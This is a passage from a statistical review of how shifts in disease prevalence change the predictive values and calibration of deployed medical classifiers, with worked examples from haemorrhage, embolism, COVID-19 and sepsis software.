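The largest of these studies concerns CINA, a rival product from Avicenna.ai. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott et al., 2021), a collaboration that included the manufacturer, tested CINA on 814 scans, of which 31% showed a haemorrhage. The US Department of Veterans Affairs then used it in a teleradiology service, in which radiologists read scans from distant hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports that only 2.7% of scans showed a haemorrhage between January 2023 and February 2024. According to *VA National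 Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne et al., 2025), this evaluation excluded the 5.5% of the 61,704 scans on which the software returned an error.

The expected PPVs below combine the sensitivity and specificity from each product's baseline test with the prevalence at the new site.

| Product and study | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected PPV | Observed PPV |
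|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID ICH, Heit and colleagues | 51.3% | 95.6% | 95.3% | baseline | 95.6% |
| RAPID ICH, Eldaya and colleagues | 12.1% | 91.9% | 84.4% | 74% | 44.7% |
| RAPID ICH, Antulov and colleagues | 7.5% | 87.3% | 74.0% | 62% | 21.3% |
| CINA, McLouth and colleagues | 31.3% | 91.4% | 97.5% | baseline | 94.3% |
| CINA, US veterans | 2.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 50% | 21.1% |

The change in prevalence affected PPV more than the change in error rates did in all three comparisons. For the veterans, lower prevalence divided the odds that an alert was correct by 16, and worse error rates divided them by nearly 4. But in both Denmark and the veterans' service, a hospital that had anticipated only the change in prevalence would still have expected more than twice the PPV it got.

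The cause of CINA's lower sensitivity and specificity is harder to identify. McLouth and colleagues had two neuroradiologists read every scan, while the veterans' study relied on the routine reports, so some of the difference may come from the reference diagnoses. Bleed size may also matter, since CINA found only 72% of bleeds under 5 mL in the baseline test.

In the veterans' study, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a scan that CINA had wrongly flagged, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds on a healthy scan it had not flagged. Over 4,464 false alarms, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. Radiologists might have spent some of that extra time anyway, because images that the software misclassifies may also be harder for people to read.

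Other products have kept a high PPV at low prevalence. Aidoc's haemorrhage software had a PPV of 81.3% on 3,605 consecutive emergency scans, 9.7% of them positive. Bayes' rule gives this PPV for the software's sensitivity of 92.3% and specificity of 97.7%, though *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* calls it unexpectedly lower than in earlier studies. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that Viz.ai's product also had a PPV of 81%, with a specificity of 98%, on 4,203 consecutive scans in Florida. The Danish department's prevalence was only slightly lower, but RAPID ICH wrongly flagged 26% of the department's scans without haemorrhage, compared with about 2% for these two products.

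### Emergency, inpatient and outpatient scans

Prevalence can differ as much between departments as between hospitals. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) studied Aidoc's haemorrhage software in live use at a Chicago hospital and reported a PPV of 85.9% over all 8,723 scans. It gives the number of flagged scans in each department, but not the PPV. The confusion-matrix estimator can turn those counts into approximate prevalences and PPVs if the overall sensitivity (88.4%) and specificity (96.1%) held in every department.

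| Department | Scans | Flagged | Estimated prevalence | Estimated PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 3,599 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 32% |
| Outpatient | 418 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 61% |
| Inpatient | 3,587 | 40.6% | 43% | 95% |

The emergency PPV is the least certain, because most of the flagged scans there would be false alarms and a small error in specificity would change the PPV a lot. Varying specificity alone across its published 95% interval gives a PPV between 23% and 39%. Even so, the overall PPV of 85.9% mainly reflects the inpatients, who supplied four in five of the alerts, and an emergency doctor who relied on it would probably trust the alerts far too much.

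A higher estimated PPV did not mean a greater benefit from the alerts. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans after an average of 70 minutes, compared with 674 minutes for unflagged ones. In the emergency department, where they already opened scans quickly, the difference was 13 minutes and could have been due to chance.

Prevalence can also differ between groups of patients within one department. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* included 682 patients, and haemorrhage was present in 38.4% of those with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. If the software's error rates were the same in both groups, the odds that an alert was correct would be almost six times as high after major trauma.

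Very high specificity can make alerts useful even for a rare finding. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Aidoc software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on scans ordered for other reasons. During four months of live use in Dublin, the software analysed 4,344 scans, of which 32 (0.7%) showed an embolism. It found 21 of the 32 and raised six false alarms, so its PPV was 77.8%. With a specificity of 99% instead of 99.9%, the PPV would have been about 33%.

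Radiologists reported such clots on 0.25% of outpatient scans, 0.52% of emergency scans and 1.4% of inpatient scans in that period. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in all three groups, the PPV would be roughly 54%, 71% and 87%, respectively. These estimates depend on a false-alarm rate based on six scans, and on routine reports, which may have missed some of the clots that the software also missed.

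A classifier can have close to its expected PPV even when it misses far more cases than expected. Troutt, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm*, ran Viz.ai's embolism software on stored scans, including 130 that doctors had ordered because they suspected an embolism. Fifteen of the 130 showed one. At that prevalence, the manufacturer's stated sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 92% give an expected PPV of 60%. The observed PPV was 57%, although the software missed seven of the 15 embolisms. Its specificity was 95%, higher than stated, and the resulting drop in false positives kept the PPV near the expected value.

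The software found one of seven embolisms on 63 chest scans ordered for other reasons. The prevalence was 11%, almost the same as in the other group, so it cannot explain the lower sensitivity. Troutt and colleagues point to smaller clots and to scans not timed to show the lung arteries well. With so few cases, chance could also account for much of the difference.

The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports a similar contrast between settings outside imaging. Classifiers that read electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart had positive predictive values of 4.9 to 6.9% among outpatients and 32.0 to 83.3% in groups where the condition was more common. The studies also used different cut-offs and definitions of disease, so prevalence explains only part of the difference.

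### Why results from enriched test sets do not carry over

Developers often enrich a test set by including a larger share of diseased patients than a clinic would see, because measuring sensitivity precisely takes many diseased patients. At the veterans' prevalence of 2.7%, finding 158 haemorrhages, as many as Heit and colleagues had, would take nearly 6,000 scans. However, the PPV from an enriched test set is misleading as a forecast of the PPV in a clinic.

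To reach a PPV of 95.6% at the Danish prevalence, RAPID ICH would have needed a specificity of 99.6%, or fewer than four false alarms per 1,000 scans without a haemorrhage. It had 47 per 1,000 in the enriched test. Even if the software had found every haemorrhage, its specificity of 95.3% would have limited its PPV to 63% at that prevalence.

Improved software can reach such a figure. Antulov and colleagues cite a study of a newer version, RAPID ICH 3.0, in which 10.7% of scans showed a haemorrhage. At that prevalence, the software's sensitivity of 96.2% and specificity of 99.5% imply a PPV of about 96%. The Danish results therefore should not be taken to describe the current product.

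Some published PPVs are calculated from an assumed prevalence. McLouth and colleagues calculated that CINA's PPV would be 80.2% at a prevalence of 10% and 97.3% at 50%. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Diagnosis and Management of Stroke* gives CINA's PPV as 80 to 97%, which matches those figures, but the passage does not mention the assumed prevalences. Actual prevalence can be well below 10%, as it was at the veterans' service (2.7%), so a reader could mistake 80% for the worst case.

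Accuracy, the share of patients the classifier gets right, also depends on prevalence. It equals Se × p + Sp × (1 − p), so it moves towards the sensitivity as disease becomes more common and towards the specificity as it becomes rarer. In the pneumonia study, the NIH network had an accuracy of 25.5% on NIH images and 47.6% on Mount Sinai images, at cut-offs giving 95% sensitivity in both places. Its specificity and AUROC were lower at Mount Sinai. Accuracy rose only because a much larger share of patients there had pneumonia, which the network seldom missed.

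Researchers can prevent the misunderstanding by converting the PPV themselves. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* used a test set in which half the brain scans showed a stroke. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, wrongly flagged 16.4% of the other scans, and about 86% of its positive calls were correct. The researchers calculated that the PPV would be about 43% among all 990 eligible scans, of which 11.1% showed a stroke. This is only an expected PPV, and the haemorrhage studies give reason to treat such a figure as optimistic until someone tests the classifier on consecutive patients.

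Enriched training data may cause another problem by including too few healthy patients. *Development and External Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes a network for detecting subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, trained on 90 scans with the condition and only 22 without. On 1,379 scans from two other countries, it found 136 of 137 haemorrhages but wrongly flagged 37% of the remaining scans, possibly because it was trained on so few healthy ones. Its PPV was about 23%. The same error rates would give a PPV of 4% at the 1.5% prevalence found in a set of consecutive scans from Finnish hospitals.

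Enrichment also distorts estimates of how much work a classifier could save. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews publications whose estimates of the share of chest X-rays that software could handle without a radiologist range from 15.0% to 99.8%. The review attributes the range mostly to whether researchers sampled an ordinary population or one with an increased risk of disease. In a study of more than half a million ordinary cases, the share was 54.8%.

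A negative predictive value (NPV) from a sample with little disease also does not apply where the disease is more common. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department where software had an NPV of 99.7% for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, although it missed one of the four cases among 346 X-rays. The review warns against applying that figure in settings with more pneumothorax, such as major trauma.

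## Changes in prevalence over time and during COVID-19

Comparing the same hospital at two dates avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between hospitals, because the scanners and most of the staff stay the same. Prevalence, however, can rise or fall within weeks. COVID-19 led to many such comparisons, some of them with classifiers in live use. But prevalence seldom changed alone, because the epidemic also changed who came to hospital, who was tested and how ill the infected patients were.

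### A new disease or a changed prevalence

Whether COVID-19 was a prevalence shift depends on what the developers trained the classifier to recognise. A model built before 2020 had no COVID-19 patients in its training data, so the epidemic introduced a new disease whose patients might resemble the model's diseased group, its healthy group or neither. For a model trained to recognise COVID-19, a new wave could be a prevalence shift if the label-shift assumption held.

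Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*. They class the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia alongside bacterial pneumonia as "concept shift", and changes such as new imaging equipment as "data shift". Their vaccination example is harder to classify. They warn that a model trained to predict death in unvaccinated COVID-19 patients would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. The prior-shift correction could fix the predictions if vaccination only made deaths rarer, but it would not be enough if vaccination also changed how the patients who died, or those who survived, looked on admission.

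Uninfected patients can also differ between training and deployment. Developers often took COVID-negative examples from before the pandemic, when they could be sure that nobody was infected. In use, the model had to distinguish infected patients from people who had other illnesses during the pandemic, many with similar symptoms.

### The Minnesota deployment

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a COVID-19 classifier in live use at 12 Minnesota hospitals. From 10 November 2020, the classifier scored chest X-rays from 0 to 1 in the electronic health record, for investigational purposes. The share of scored images that came from patients with COVID-19 fell from 20.4% (139 of 683) in the first week to 4.8% (258 of 5,335) in weeks 8 to 19, from January to mid-March 2021.

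The AUROC was 0.70 in both periods (95% intervals 0.65 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.73), and Sun and colleagues concluded that there was no significant drift. That conclusion applies only to how well the model ranks cases, because the AUROC does not depend on prevalence. If error rates stay constant, this fall in prevalence cuts the odds that an alarm is correct to one fifth.

The paper does report precision, which is normally another name for PPV and so should show such a fall. For weeks 8 to 19, it gives a precision of 0.97 and a recall, or sensitivity, of 0.45. If those figures described the infected patients, the model would have flagged 116 of them and only about four of the 5,077 uninfected patients. That is very hard to believe, because half of the infected patients scored about 0.1 or less and a quarter of the uninfected patients scored about 0.1 or more. A cut-off low enough to catch 45%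 of infections would probably have flagged hundreds of uninfected patients.

The trend over time is in the same direction. Sun and colleagues divided weeks 8 to 19 into four periods with equal numbers of images. The last column is reconstructed from their rounded figures.

| Period in 2021 | Prevalence | AUROC | Reported precision | Share without COVID-19 | Implied PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
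| 1–11 January | 7.1% | 0.69 | 0.95 | 92.9% | 9% |
| 12–20 January | 5.0% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 95.0% | 6% |
| 21 January–1 February | 3.8% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 96.2% | 5% |
| 2 February–18 March | 3.5% | 0.74 | 0.98 | 96.5% | 5% |

The reported precision is almost certainly an NPV, because it rose as COVID-19 became rarer and stayed about two percentage points above the share of patients without it. If the reported recall also describes the uninfected patients, it is a specificity of 45%. The two figures would then imply a sensitivity of about 73% and a PPV of about 6% over weeks 8 to 19, or about fifteen false positives per true positive. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV in the first week would have been 25%, or about three false positives per true positive.

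The precision figures do not support Sun and colleagues' statement that the model was typically right about COVID-19 when it gave a high score, though this may hold for the very highest scores. They also describe the last period as the model's best, but the 95% interval for that period's AUROC of 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) overlaps those of the other periods. The model's precision in the last period was high partly because COVID-19 was then at its rarest.

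The research team had looked into prevalence before launch. They took 7,005 images from July 2020, of which 25.4% came from infected patients, and drew samples with ratios of infected to uninfected patients from 1:1 to 1:20. A ratio of 1:20 is a prevalence of 4.8%, the same as the hospitals saw the following winter. For each ratio, the team calculated the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the PPV over all levels of sensitivity and, unlike the AUROC, depends on prevalence. The AUPRC of a program that guesses at random falls from about 0.50 at 1:1 to 0.05 at 1:20. The team reported the model's results in a supplement, and their account of the live deployment relies mainly on the AUROC.

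Factors other than the epidemic could also have changed the prevalence among scored images. The live system scored only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative. Faster testing would therefore lower the prevalence even if the number of infected patients arriving stayed the same, because more of them would test positive before their X-ray and be excluded. Rapid tests were coming into wide use around that time. The 4.8% figure is the prevalence among patients the model scored, so it is the right one for calculating the model's PPV, but it does not measure how common COVID-19 was in the hospitals.

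The same selection may explain part of an earlier fall in AUROC, from 0.80 on the July images to 0.70 in live use. Sun and colleagues suggest the model might have done better if it had also scored patients already known to be infected. A wave of milder disease would lower sensitivity at a fixed cut-off, because infected patients who needed intensive care had a median score of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for milder cases.

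It is unknown whether calibration worsened, because the published results do not compare the mean score with the share of infected patients in either period. The developers averaged the training loss separately over infected and uninfected patients so that the small number of COVID-19 images would not hinder learning. Scores from a model trained this way may not match observed frequencies at any prevalence.

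### Sepsis alerts during the first wave

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records supplier Epic, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predates COVID-19. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many patients reached the alert threshold, allowing at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

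Three weeks before that date, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later it was 23%, with about 1,500 alerts a day.

Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The drop in patient numbers therefore explains less than half of the rise, and the other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were more ill, or whom the model scored as more ill.

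The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported receiving too many. Wong and colleagues cite a 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues for this episode. It has become a standard example of dataset shift, the general term for a mismatch between a model's training data and its current patients. The alert count confirms the nurses' impression that alerts had increased, but it does not establish that a larger share were wrong.

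The study did not compare the alerts with diagnoses, so it reports no PPV, sensitivity or calibration. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Even those alerts could have led to the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection.

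The prevalence of sepsis is also unclear because it depends on whether severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* counted patients as having sepsis only if their organ function worsened and doctors had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. Two patients equally ill with COVID-19 could therefore be classified differently if only one of them had been prescribed antibiotics as a precaution.

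That study measured predictive values for version 1 of the model in 145,885 emergency visits during 2023. Counting only sepsis within six hours of the alert, the PPV was 7.6% and the NPV 97.7%. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis at some point, so counting sepsis at any point in the visit raises the apparent PPV fourfold. The same departments have no matching figure from before the pandemic, so the 7.6% cannot show whether COVID-19 made the alerts less reliable.

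Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated version 2 in 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but the PPV was still low and staff still faced many alerts. Performance also varied considerably between institutions, and the study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally.

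A hospital that applied the confusion-matrix estimator to its sepsis alerts in April 2020 would have concluded that sepsis had become much more common. The estimator does not account for new diseases, and the hospital could not have detected one from the alerts alone. The same limitation applies wherever staff monitor a classifier's outputs without diagnoses, as researchers have done in Ontario hospitals.

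### COVID-19 classifiers followed across waves

Models trained on COVID-19 patients offer a closer example of true prevalence shift. Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, studied CURIAL, a family of classifiers that detect COVID-19 from vital signs and routine blood tests. The developers trained them on data from 701 infected emergency patients in Oxford during the first wave and 114,957 emergency visits there before the pandemic.

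The research team first applied the classifiers to records from the second wave (October 2020 to March 2021), when 2,012 of 22,857 patients (8.8%) tested positive. At the cut-off meant to give 80% sensitivity, CURIAL-Rapide, the version that needs the fewest blood tests, had 74.7% sensitivity and 78.6% specificity. Those rates imply a PPV of about 25% and an NPV of 97%, slightly below the NPV of more than 98% reported in the paper.

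Soltan and colleagues also report that the models were well calibrated during this wave. Few other studies have checked a COVID-19 classifier's calibration in later patients, but this check covers a single period, and prevalence fell sharply soon afterwards.

From February to May 2021, Soltan and colleagues ran CURIAL-Rapide live in an Oxford emergency department, using a bedside blood analyser and keeping the predictions from the doctors. They had planned for a prevalence of 15%, but only ten of the 436 patients with a PCR test (2.3%) were infected. They attributed the low prevalence to government restrictions and vaccination.

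| | Plan for the pilot | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 75% | 85.4% |
| PPV | 36% | 11.9% |
| NPV | 95.5% | 99.7% |

The two planned predictive values follow from Bayes' rule and the team's planning assumptions. The lower prevalence alone would have cut the PPV to about 7%, but specificity was higher than planned, which raised the PPV to 11.9%. Doctors' first impressions had a PPV of 10.2% in the same patients, so the rarity of COVID-19 made their suspicions unreliable too.

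Specificity changed as well as prevalence. At the cut-off for 80% sensitivity, it rose from 78.6% in the second wave to 85.4% in the pilot (95% interval 81.3% to 88.7%), so the uninfected patients or their measurements must have differed. The pilot included only patients sent to a bed during the day, and it used a different blood analyser.

Low prevalence also left little evidence about sensitivity. The 87.5% sensitivity is based on seven of eight infected patients, and its confidence interval runs from 52.9% to 97.8%. The one missed patient had tested positive ten days earlier, had no COVID-19 symptoms and may have carried only leftover viral fragments. The plan had called for at least 410 patients, about 60 of them infected. At the actual prevalence, finding 60 infected patients would have required testing more than 2,600 people.

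Prevalence can also rise sharply after developers finish training. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, using records from a hospital in Linz, Austria. Of the 6,504 cases tested between March and October 2020, 291 (4.5%) were positive at some point, compared with 785 of 2,636 (30%) in November and December.

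They trained six types of classifier and evaluated each in three ways. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which did best on the later patients.

| Test data | Share positive | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, including pre-pandemic patients | 1.2% | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| Random sample of patients tested in 2020 | 8.2% | 0.917 | 0.622 |
| All patients tested in November and December 2020 | 31.6% | 0.814 | 0.708 |

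The AUROC fell at each step because the classifier became worse at separating the two groups, while the AUPRC rose because the disease became more common. Someone who looked only at the AUPRC would wrongly think the classifier had improved. Roland and colleagues note that the AUPRC depends on prevalence and base their comparison on the AUROC.

Label shift alone should not change the AUROC, so its fall shows that the patients themselves had changed. The first drop came from removing the 2019 patients, who were a broad mix and easier to distinguish from COVID-19 cases. Doctors had often tested the 2020 patients because they looked as if they might have COVID-19. The second drop came with time, as average blood values among infected patients shifted during 2020. Roland and colleagues list virus mutations, changes in testing technology and the time of year among the possible reasons.

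All six classifiers performed worse on the later patients, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.016. This is the probability that six fair coin tosses all land heads, which assumes that the six results are independent. They are not independent, because the classifiers were trained on the same patients, so the size of the drop is better evidence than the p-value.

The study set cut-offs to reach a target NPV on validation data, a method that depends heavily on prevalence. In the experiment with later patients, the training and validation data together included everyone from 2019, and only about 0.4% of cases were positive. A classifier that labelled every case negative would have had an NPV of 99.6% on those data and about 70% in November and December.

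Dardenne, Locquet and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for diagnosis of COVID-19 among adult patients*, applied six published COVID-19 scores to the records of 1,618 emergency patients in Liège, Belgium. The share who tested positive was 25% in the first wave, 7% between the waves and 43% in the second. They calculated sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration for each wave, and concluded that all remained stable. But sensitivity, specificity and predictive values cannot all remain stable when prevalence changes this much, because predictive values depend on prevalence.

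Sensitivity, specificity and PPV cannot all have stayed exactly constant, because prevalence was higher in the second wave. One of the scores had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 66% over the whole period. With those rates, its PPV would be 45% in the first wave and 66% in the second. For PPV to stay constant, sensitivity or specificity would have had to fall just enough in the second wave to offset the higher prevalence.

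Where an original publication did not give a model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of its predictions, Dardenne and colleagues estimated it from the Liège patients. This adjustment forces the model's overall predictions to match the local prevalence. All three models for which they measured calibration had an overall error of zero, as expected after such an adjustment, so the result is little evidence of how the original models would have performed. The sample was also selective, because it excluded the roughly 80% of the original patients who lacked a PCR result or the necessary blood tests, or were under 18.

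*Development of a diagnostic multivariable prediction model of a positive SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR result* studied hospital workers in Bogotá. Its model had an AUROC of 0.78 in cross-validation on the development data. In later tests, the AUROC was 0.81 when the Omicron variant was dominant and 0.93 in 580 episodes from periods when fewer than 15% of tests in the city were positive. The rise to 0.93 again suggests a change in the people tested.

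The study calls calibration adequate in both situations because a statistical test found no significant error, but with a few hundred episodes such a test can miss a sizeable error. The study also calculates that at a positivity of 10% the model would classify 91% of workers correctly, compared with 90% if every worker were classified as uninfected. PPV is more informative, and would be about 60% given the model's sensitivity of 40% and specificity of 97%.

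### Deaths, severity and calibration

The clearest measurements of calibration across waves come from models that predict severe illness or death instead of diagnosing COVID-19. For these models, the share of patients who die or need intensive treatment takes the place of prevalence in the arithmetic. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model to predict adverse outcome in patients presenting to emergency departments with suspected covid-19 infection* reports a risk of an adverse outcome of 35.7% with the ancestral and Eta strains and 1.98% in the Omicron wave. Its test groups came from different places as well as different waves, so changes in the virus and vaccination may not explain the whole gap.

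*Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool for Patients Hospitalized With COVID-19* retrospectively compared a model's performance on 2,892 new patients at six hospitals with its performance in an earlier validation. Most measures declined only modestly, but the PPV fell more, probably because deaths and mechanical ventilation had become much rarer. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. Better treatment and a different mix of patients may have contributed to the lower outcome rate.

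Giving models the current infection rate as an input did not fully solve the problem in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population using the OpenSAFELY platform*, which compared models with and without such an input. Models without the input ranked people well in other regions and periods, but their predicted probabilities were poor. Models with the input depended heavily on how well the chosen measure tracked infections. Their calibration, but not their ranking, also worsened in the third validation period, when infections followed a pattern absent from the development data.

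Calibration can drift even when the outcome rate stays constant. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics and Exploratory Evaluation in Mexico* (2026) includes a retrospective analysis of 1,618 patients from Barcelona over three waves.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,071 | 181 | 366 |
| Observed deaths within 45 days | 20.1% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
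| Mean predicted probability of death | 18.1% | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| Observed minus predicted, percentage points | +2.0 | −1.5 | −4.1 |
| AUROC | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.789 |

The differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but the change in the overall level of the predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The model predicted a higher risk of death for later patients, but about the same share died. A hospital that estimated mortality from the model's outputs would therefore have concluded that mortality was rising. Better treatment of equally ill patients would produce this pattern, though the figures cannot confirm this. A prior-shift correction based on the true death rates would have barely changed the predictions, because those rates had hardly changed.

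## Whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes

Estimating prevalence from a classifier's outputs relies on the label-shift assumption. But whatever changed the prevalence, such as a milder virus or a stricter referral rule, may also have changed the kinds of patients in the diseased and healthy groups, in which case the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Evidence from studies of diagnostic tests

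One reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses, containing 416 studies of many kinds of medical test, compared studies of the same test at different prevalences. In eight meta-analyses, accuracy varied with prevalence by more than chance would explain. Specificity was lower where the disease was more common in all eight, and sensitivity was higher in two. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) also reports this average.

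One of the largest changes was in CT for pulmonary embolism. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%. A positive scan multiplied the odds of an embolism by about 25 at the lowest prevalence and by little more than 2 at the highest.

A later analysis of 6,909 studies from Cochrane reviews also found that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower when prevalence was higher. It compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. On average, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest. The pattern also held for imaging tests.

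These are averages over studies that may also have used different cut-offs and reference tests, and individual tests often differ from them. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral to a specialist. The median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after it, but the differences in accuracy followed no general pattern. All seven symptoms and signs were more sensitive before referral. The one imaging test, ultrasound for sinusitis, was 22 percentage points less sensitive and 7 points less specific before referral.

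*Explaining differences in diagnostic test accuracy between primary and secondary care* (Vijfschagt, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary patient-level results for faecal calprotectin, a stool test for bowel inflammation, that also go against the average trend. The test's sensitivity was 89% in primary care, where prevalence was 11%, and 76% in hospital care, where prevalence was 41%. A hospital therefore cannot correct its prevalence estimate by assuming that its own classifier follows the average trend.

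Even the average change in specificity is large enough to distort a prevalence estimate. In the worked example, prevalence falls from 20.4% to 4.8%. If specificity followed the average in the 416 studies, it would rise from 90% to about 92.5%. The classifier would then flag 11.0% of patients instead of 13.4%, and the confusion-matrix estimator would put prevalence at 1.4% instead of 4.8%.

The specificity of the COVID-19 classifier CURIAL-Rapide rose from 78.6% in the second wave to 85.4% in the live Oxford pilot, perhaps partly because the pilot used a different blood analyser. Based on the pilot's error rates, the classifier flagged about 16% of patients. At the second-wave specificity, it would have flagged 21% even if nobody had been infected, so using that specificity in the confusion-matrix formula would have given a prevalence of about −10% instead of 2.3%.

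### Milder disease

*Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig) lists several mechanisms that could cause this variation. One is that higher prevalence often comes with more severe disease, which tests detect more easily.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood glucose. The simulated test measures glucose with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. When average glucose in the population falls, fewer people have diabetes, and a larger share of those who do are only just above the threshold. Sensitivity therefore falls, while specificity rises because a larger share of people without diabetes are well below the threshold. Each varied by about 30 percentage points over the simulated range of prevalence.

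However, prevalence did not determine the error rates. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95% in that simulation, but they were 98% and 99% in another where diseased and healthy people formed two well-separated groups.

In the Minnesota deployment, an example from imaging, the classifier gave severe COVID-19 cases a median score of 0.2 and milder ones 0.1. The two groups overlapped a great deal, with the middle half of scores running from 0.0 to 1.0 in severe disease and from 0.0 to 0.8 in milder disease, so many severe cases also scored close to zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model fails to detect mild cases, whose X-rays may show very little.

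Suppose the example classifier flags 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If two thirds of the diseased patients in the development data had severe disease, its overall sensitivity was 80%. The table shows how the prevalence estimate changes when only the share of severe cases changes, with true prevalence held at 4.8% and specificity at 90%.

| Severe cases among the diseased | Sensitivity | Patients flagged | Estimated prevalence |
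|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 80% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| One third | 70% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| None | 60% | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The estimate falls even though prevalence has not changed. If every case were mild, the estimate would be 29% too low at any prevalence, because a mild case raises the expected number of alarms by only 0.5 (0.60 − 0.10), while the formula assumes 0.7. In an epidemic whose cases become milder as they become rarer, the estimate would fall by more than the true prevalence.

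### Referral

Doctors' decisions about whom to send for a scan affect which healthy people are tested as well as which diseased ones. Vijfschagt and colleagues describe the usual expectation that referred patients with the disease have clearer symptoms, which raises sensitivity, and that referred patients without it resemble diseased patients more closely, which lowers specificity.

*Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* gives a direct example from routine UK records of 5,970 primary care tests, of which 210 (3.5%) came from patients with the disease. Specificity was 61.5% overall but lower among the just over half of tests that led to a referral, because the patients whom doctors did not refer were mainly true negatives. If doctors had referred every patient with a positive result and filled the remaining places with patients who had tested negative, specificity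 among the referred patients would have been only about 23%, with no change in the test.

The effect on an imaging classifier should usually be weaker, because doctors seldom know its score before they order the scan. But they do act on symptoms and earlier tests that are related to what the scan will show. This may be why the Linz blood-test classifier had a lower AUROC among people whom doctors had tested for COVID-19 than in a sample that included pre-pandemic patients.

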